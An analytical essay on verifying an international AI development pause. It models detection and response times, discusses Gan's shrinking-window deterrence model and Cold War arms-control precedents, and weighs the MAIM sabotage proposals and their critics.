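If a violation would put the violator beyond punishment, the other parties have to stop it before it succeeds. When breakout takes time B and a response takes a shorter time L, they need convincing evidence within B − L of the start of the breakout.

Suppose that detection is equally likely at any moment, with an average rate of λ per year, so that the average detection delay is 1/λ. The chance that a violation is still unknown after t years is exp(−λt). The chance of catching it in time is then

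1 − exp(−λ(B − L))

| Kind of violation | Average detection delay | Breakout time | Response time | Chance of catching it in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm, poorly monitored | 6 years | 10 years | 1 year | 78% |
| Fast project, poorly monitored | 6 years | 1 year | 6 months | 8% |
| Fast project, closely monitored | 1 month | 6 months | 3 months | 95% |

The average warning margin doesn't show how many violations the parties would catch in time. For the slow harm, the margin averages three years, yet more than a fifth of violators would finish before anyone could stop them. If the average margin were zero, the parties would still catch 63% of violations in time, because most detections come sooner than the average.

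Response time matters much more where detection is quick. For the poorly monitored fast project, cutting the response time from six months to zero would raise the chance only from 8% to 15%. For the closely monitored one, two more months of deliberation would lower the chance from 95% to 63%, and three more months would lower it to zero.

A constant detection rate is a simplification. Buying chips and putting up a building are easier to detect than running the data centre, so a hidden data centre that goes undetected for its first year may be much harder to find in its second. The formula also ignores false alarms.

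Engineers can estimate the chance of catching a violation, but they cannot say what chance is high enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this question divided the negotiators of a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not findings from seismology. The two countries also had other disputes, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

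### Why the time to respond shrinks during a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan (2026) applies this comparison to a two-country agreement to pause AI development. Gan finds that the time available for detection and response gets shorter every month the pause lasts, even if both countries comply.

In his model one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop trying to make their AI more capable, but they continue their safety research and go on adding chips. Then the follower secretly resumes. The leader stays paused until it has detected this and restarted its own programme, or until the pause was due to end anyway. If D is the detection delay, ℓ the time needed to restart and T the time the follower needs to catch up, an alarm comes early enough for the leader to restart in front only if

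D + ℓ < T

This is the condition for a positive warning margin, with catch-up time as the breakout time.

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lead. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that leak from the leader. In Gan's model, diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own slower research.

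Unlike diffusion, the follower's own research depends on how many chips it has. Gan assumes that a country's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts in month 24 begins at the same level of ability as one that starts on the first day, and inspectors see the same capability gap, but its own research goes four times as fast.

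| Month in which the follower starts cheating | Time it needs to catch up | Longest average detection delay that still deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

A standard that is good enough on the first day can therefore fail later. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, the inspectors have met a one-year standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the cheating.

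The effect is easy to check by hand for two countries with equal ability and compute. Suppose that a breakout is decisive once a secret programme has done as much research as a full-speed programme could have done in the first 12 months. A programme that starts d months into the pause does this work 2<sup>d/12</sup> times as fast and continues to accelerate, so it needs

12 × log₂(1 + 2<sup>−d/12</sup>) months

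That is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years.

#### Deterring a breakout that would usually succeed

The last column of the table looks wrong at first, because a detection delay of 31 months seems useless against a follower that needs 12. Gan's explanation is that deterrence does not require inspectors to catch most violators. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the leader detects the breakout in time, it restarts, and the violator ends up in the race. Cheating is then a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, and the follower will prefer a certain 2.5 if the chance of timely detection is at least

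(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

With 12 months available, an average delay of 31 months gives exactly this chance. But if the follower cheats anyway, because it has miscalculated or values the prize more than Gan supposes, it succeeds 68% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, inspectors would need an average delay of about five months, which by Gan's figures would lower each country's payoff by 5.2. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither would accept such inspections.

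The same limit on cost ends the agreement. Each country will pay for monitoring that detects a violation after 18 months on average, but not for faster detection. Once deterrence requires faster detection, 18.9 months into the pause, an agreement that both countries join voluntarily is no longer possible. The agreement would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and the pause could not begin if it cost twice as much.

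If the leader needs one month to restart, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it needs two, the agreement lasts until month 10.9, so one extra month of response time shortens it by about four months. Gan also considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same safety research. This makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and extends the pause to month 25.5.

A follower catches up faster when it is more like the leader. If it has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start. At Gan's baseline cost, the two could therefore never agree to a pause, but at half that cost they could.

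#### What the model leaves out

Gan's dates are illustrations, since he chose the payoffs himself and says that no evidence guides the value he gives to survival or strategic control. He also assumes that every finding is true and public, so nobody disputes it, and he does not count the secrets that a country reveals to inspectors.

The claim that the window is shrinking is better supported than the dates, since it follows from growing compute alone. It is close to Tom Davidson's "dry tinder" objection to Plan A. Gan treats the growth as given, but an agreement could limit it. MIRI's draft would let governments cap chip production. If compute stopped growing, it would no longer shorten the catch-up time, though better algorithms still could.

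Gan also assumes that a violator has won as soon as it passes the frozen leader. In his calculation, however, a leader that notices nothing and stays paused for the full 36 months still reaches the highest level of ability first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute for research. If a decisive advantage means reaching that level first, the follower's breakout achieves nothing. In Gan's model, it matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the violator can attack before the leader restarts.

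The model also shows how a threat to respond can stop being believable. Gan's payoffs assume fairly mild risks. With the risks from his full scenario, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower would know this and cheat. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, when a race is safe enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. An agreement would therefore be possible for about four months.

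### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection may not deter a violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He added in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", that a violator will look for ways to escape the penalty as well as ways to escape notice.

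*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's answers. He expected little from world opinion because people soon forget. He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up because the injured country might value other policies more than punishing an "accomplished evasion". That preference is especially likely when the evidence comes late, because the violation is then an established fact and the burden of responding is still to come.

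Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. Restorative measures bring back the situation before the agreement, for example by resuming the banned tests. He thought they would deter poorly, because the violator either gets away with it or returns to where it started. He summed up the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had never signed.

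The deterrence formula shows when he was right. A restorative response sets p at the payoff the violator would have had without any agreement. If the agreement was worth nothing to the violator, then c equals p, the fraction (d − c) / (d − p) equals 1, and no delay is short enough to deter. But if the violator gains a lot from the agreement, losing it is already a penalty. The leader in Gan's model only restarts the race, and this deters the follower because it values cooperation at 2.5 and the race at 1.0. Whether a government would value an AI pause that highly depends on the government, and one that joined only to slow down its rival would not.

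Punitive measures also harm the countries that impose them. Iklé thought these countries would have to show in advance that they were ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. The problem is worse for an AI agreement, because the obvious punishment for secret training is for everyone else to resume training, which brings back the danger the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Iklé was writing about a test ban that mainly concerned the two superpowers. Roberts found that agreements among many countries had made enforcement harder in some ways. A government has little reason to help punish a violation that does not threaten it. Middle Eastern members of the NPT took little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Many American allies had also stopped trusting US evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to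 convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia. Roberts adds that doubting the evidence was sometimes more convenient than acting on it.

An attempt at a decisive advantage in AI would threaten nearly every country, which might make a coalition easier to assemble. But the evidence would be harder to explain to them, because a mismatch between a power reading and a computing log is less persuasive than a photograph of a reactor core.

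### The START test

American officials had to decide how much undetected Soviet cheating they could tolerate. During the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in the 1970s, they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a "militarily significant" violation in time to respond and offset it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and introduced a standard of "effective verification", under which the United States should also detect smaller violations that called for a political response. It saw a country that broke treaties at will as a problem even if the country gained no military advantage. In practice, officials who defended treaties in the Senate used the two standards in much the same way.

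The negotiators applied this test to the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two countries signed in 1991 to cut their long-range nuclear forces. A 1989 American government assessment, which Gan cites, separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. *Verifying START*, published by the Arms Control Association, argued that both sides would keep forces so large that only large-scale cheating would matter militarily, and that such cheating would be easy to detect.

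The same argument returned in 2010, when the Senate debated the New START treaty. The Associated Press (2010) reported that Robert Gates, then defence secretary, had written that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" under it. If Russia exceeded the limits, the United States could put its submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads, according to Fox News's (2015) account of the letter. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) described the purpose of verification as detecting significant violations "in a timely manner before security is jeopardized".

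Critics disputed both halves of this case. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Robert Joseph, a former State Department official, told senators the treaty left "significant gaps" in the monitoring of Russian forces. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* asked whether the United States could deny a violator the benefits of its violation and restore its own security to at least the level before the agreement. In the 1970s and 1980s, many analysts doubted that the United States would respond to Soviet cheating at all, and concluded that better monitoring could not make such treaties worthwhile.

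The START test allows for some violations that will go unnoticed for years, because each side keeps enough forces to respond to a small violation. American submarines at sea, for example, would survive even if Russia had a few dozen extra warheads. In terms of the warning margin, these forces lengthen the breakout time, and warheads already in storage shorten the response time.

A similar test would help an AI agreement. A training run slightly above MIRI's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would breach the agreement but pose little threat, so inspectors would lose little by missing it for a year. The parties could concentrate on violations large enough to matter. They could also keep a reserve of chips, staff and saved models that would let them restart within weeks. A country with nuclear submarines already has another kind of reserve, unless AI makes the submarines easy to find.

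Nobody knows how large a violation of an AI agreement must be to matter. Officials in 2010 could count warheads and calculate what an extra hundred would do, but nobody can calculate what a rival could do with a model ten times better than any in existence. A test that ignores small violations is dangerous if a small violation can turn into a large one before the next inspection. Reserve chips that let honest countries restart quickly would also let a violator break out quickly.

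### Sabotage as a response

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a faster response. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

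The sabotage would begin with spying and covert interference, such as tampering with a training run to make the model worse. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling, and finally to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that large AI projects are so vulnerable that the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres builds a similar idea into a treaty.

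Sabotage is useful against the fastest violations because it needs no vote and may take days. For the closely monitored project with a six-month breakout time and an average detection delay of one month, responding in a week instead of three months raises the chance of catching the project in time from 95% to more than 99%. For the poorly monitored project with a one-year breakout time, a one-week response raises the chance only from 8% to 15%, because the saboteur still has to know what to attack.

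Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, makes this his main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to a rival's progress because a developer may advance through better algorithms that outsiders cannot see. A government could therefore miss a real breakout or attack a project that was no threat.

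Governments are more likely to attack by mistake if they act on early signs to save time. Suppose that one site in a hundred is cheating, and that a check detects 90% of cheats but raises a false alarm at 5% of honest sites. Out of 10,000 sites, the check would flag 90 cheats and 495 honest operators, so only about 15% of alarms would be genuine. Waiting for a second and third check would remove most false alarms but lengthen the detection delay. Mistaken sabotage does limited damage if it is quiet, because the victim may never be sure that anyone interfered, whereas the victim of a missile strike would know.

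Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about the stage at which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's agreement, says he thinks rivals who wait for that stage may have too little time left, and that deterrence needs clear limits much earlier. An earlier limit leaves more breakout time after a violation. But governments would then have to threaten war over activities that are not yet dangerous, and a rival may not believe them.

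In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the RAND Corporation doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, and both are safe as long as neither attacks first. Under MAIM, a government would strike first, against a rival that has attacked nobody and may have nuclear weapons. A rival that expected this could bury its data centres or spread its work over many of them, and the response would then take longer and might fail.

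These objections apply less strongly to sabotage that follows a breach of a treaty. An agreement provides a clear limit, inspectors who can check an alarm, and a record of who promised what. Governments would still have to be willing to risk a war, and whether they would be is no clearer here than it was when Iklé raised the question in 1961.

### Evidence that comes after the model exists

Daley thinks a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to the other side's markets.

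His phrase is accurate if the finished model is itself the danger. If its developers cannot control it, or if it can disable a rival's armed forces within weeks, late evidence is useful only for explaining to the victims what happened.

If a finished model still needs a year of further research, the other parties can use that year to restart their own training, as well as to restrict chips and repair flaws as they would after a theft of weights. If the hidden project has far fewer chips than they do, a few months' delay would not obviously make them lose the lead.

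Late evidence also matters before the violation, because the violator cannot know whether its advantage will be decisive. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last. The deterrence formula can include this doubt. Let s be the violator's own estimate of the chance that it will win outright, which would bring it a benefit of w a year, and suppose that otherwise the penalty arrives after two years. With the payoffs used above, complying is better as long as

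s × w + (1 − s) × 1 ≤ 2.5

| Benefit of a decisive advantage, w (complying gives 3) | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.5% |

Punishment after two years strongly deters a government that wants a moderate advantage and thinks it probably will not get one. It does almost nothing to deter a government that expects AI to settle the balance of power permanently, because even a 2% chance of success would be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

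The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert Chinese project would succeed in its scenario below 10%, and concludes that the attempt would not be worth making. By the formula, that conclusion holds if a decisive advantage is worth less than about 16, or five times the benefit of complying. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might gain even if the covert project failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States in the meantime. A government that reasoned this way would be in the position Iklé described, with little to lose from exposure. To deter it, the other parties would need penalties beyond ending the deal, and the government would have to believe that they would impose them.
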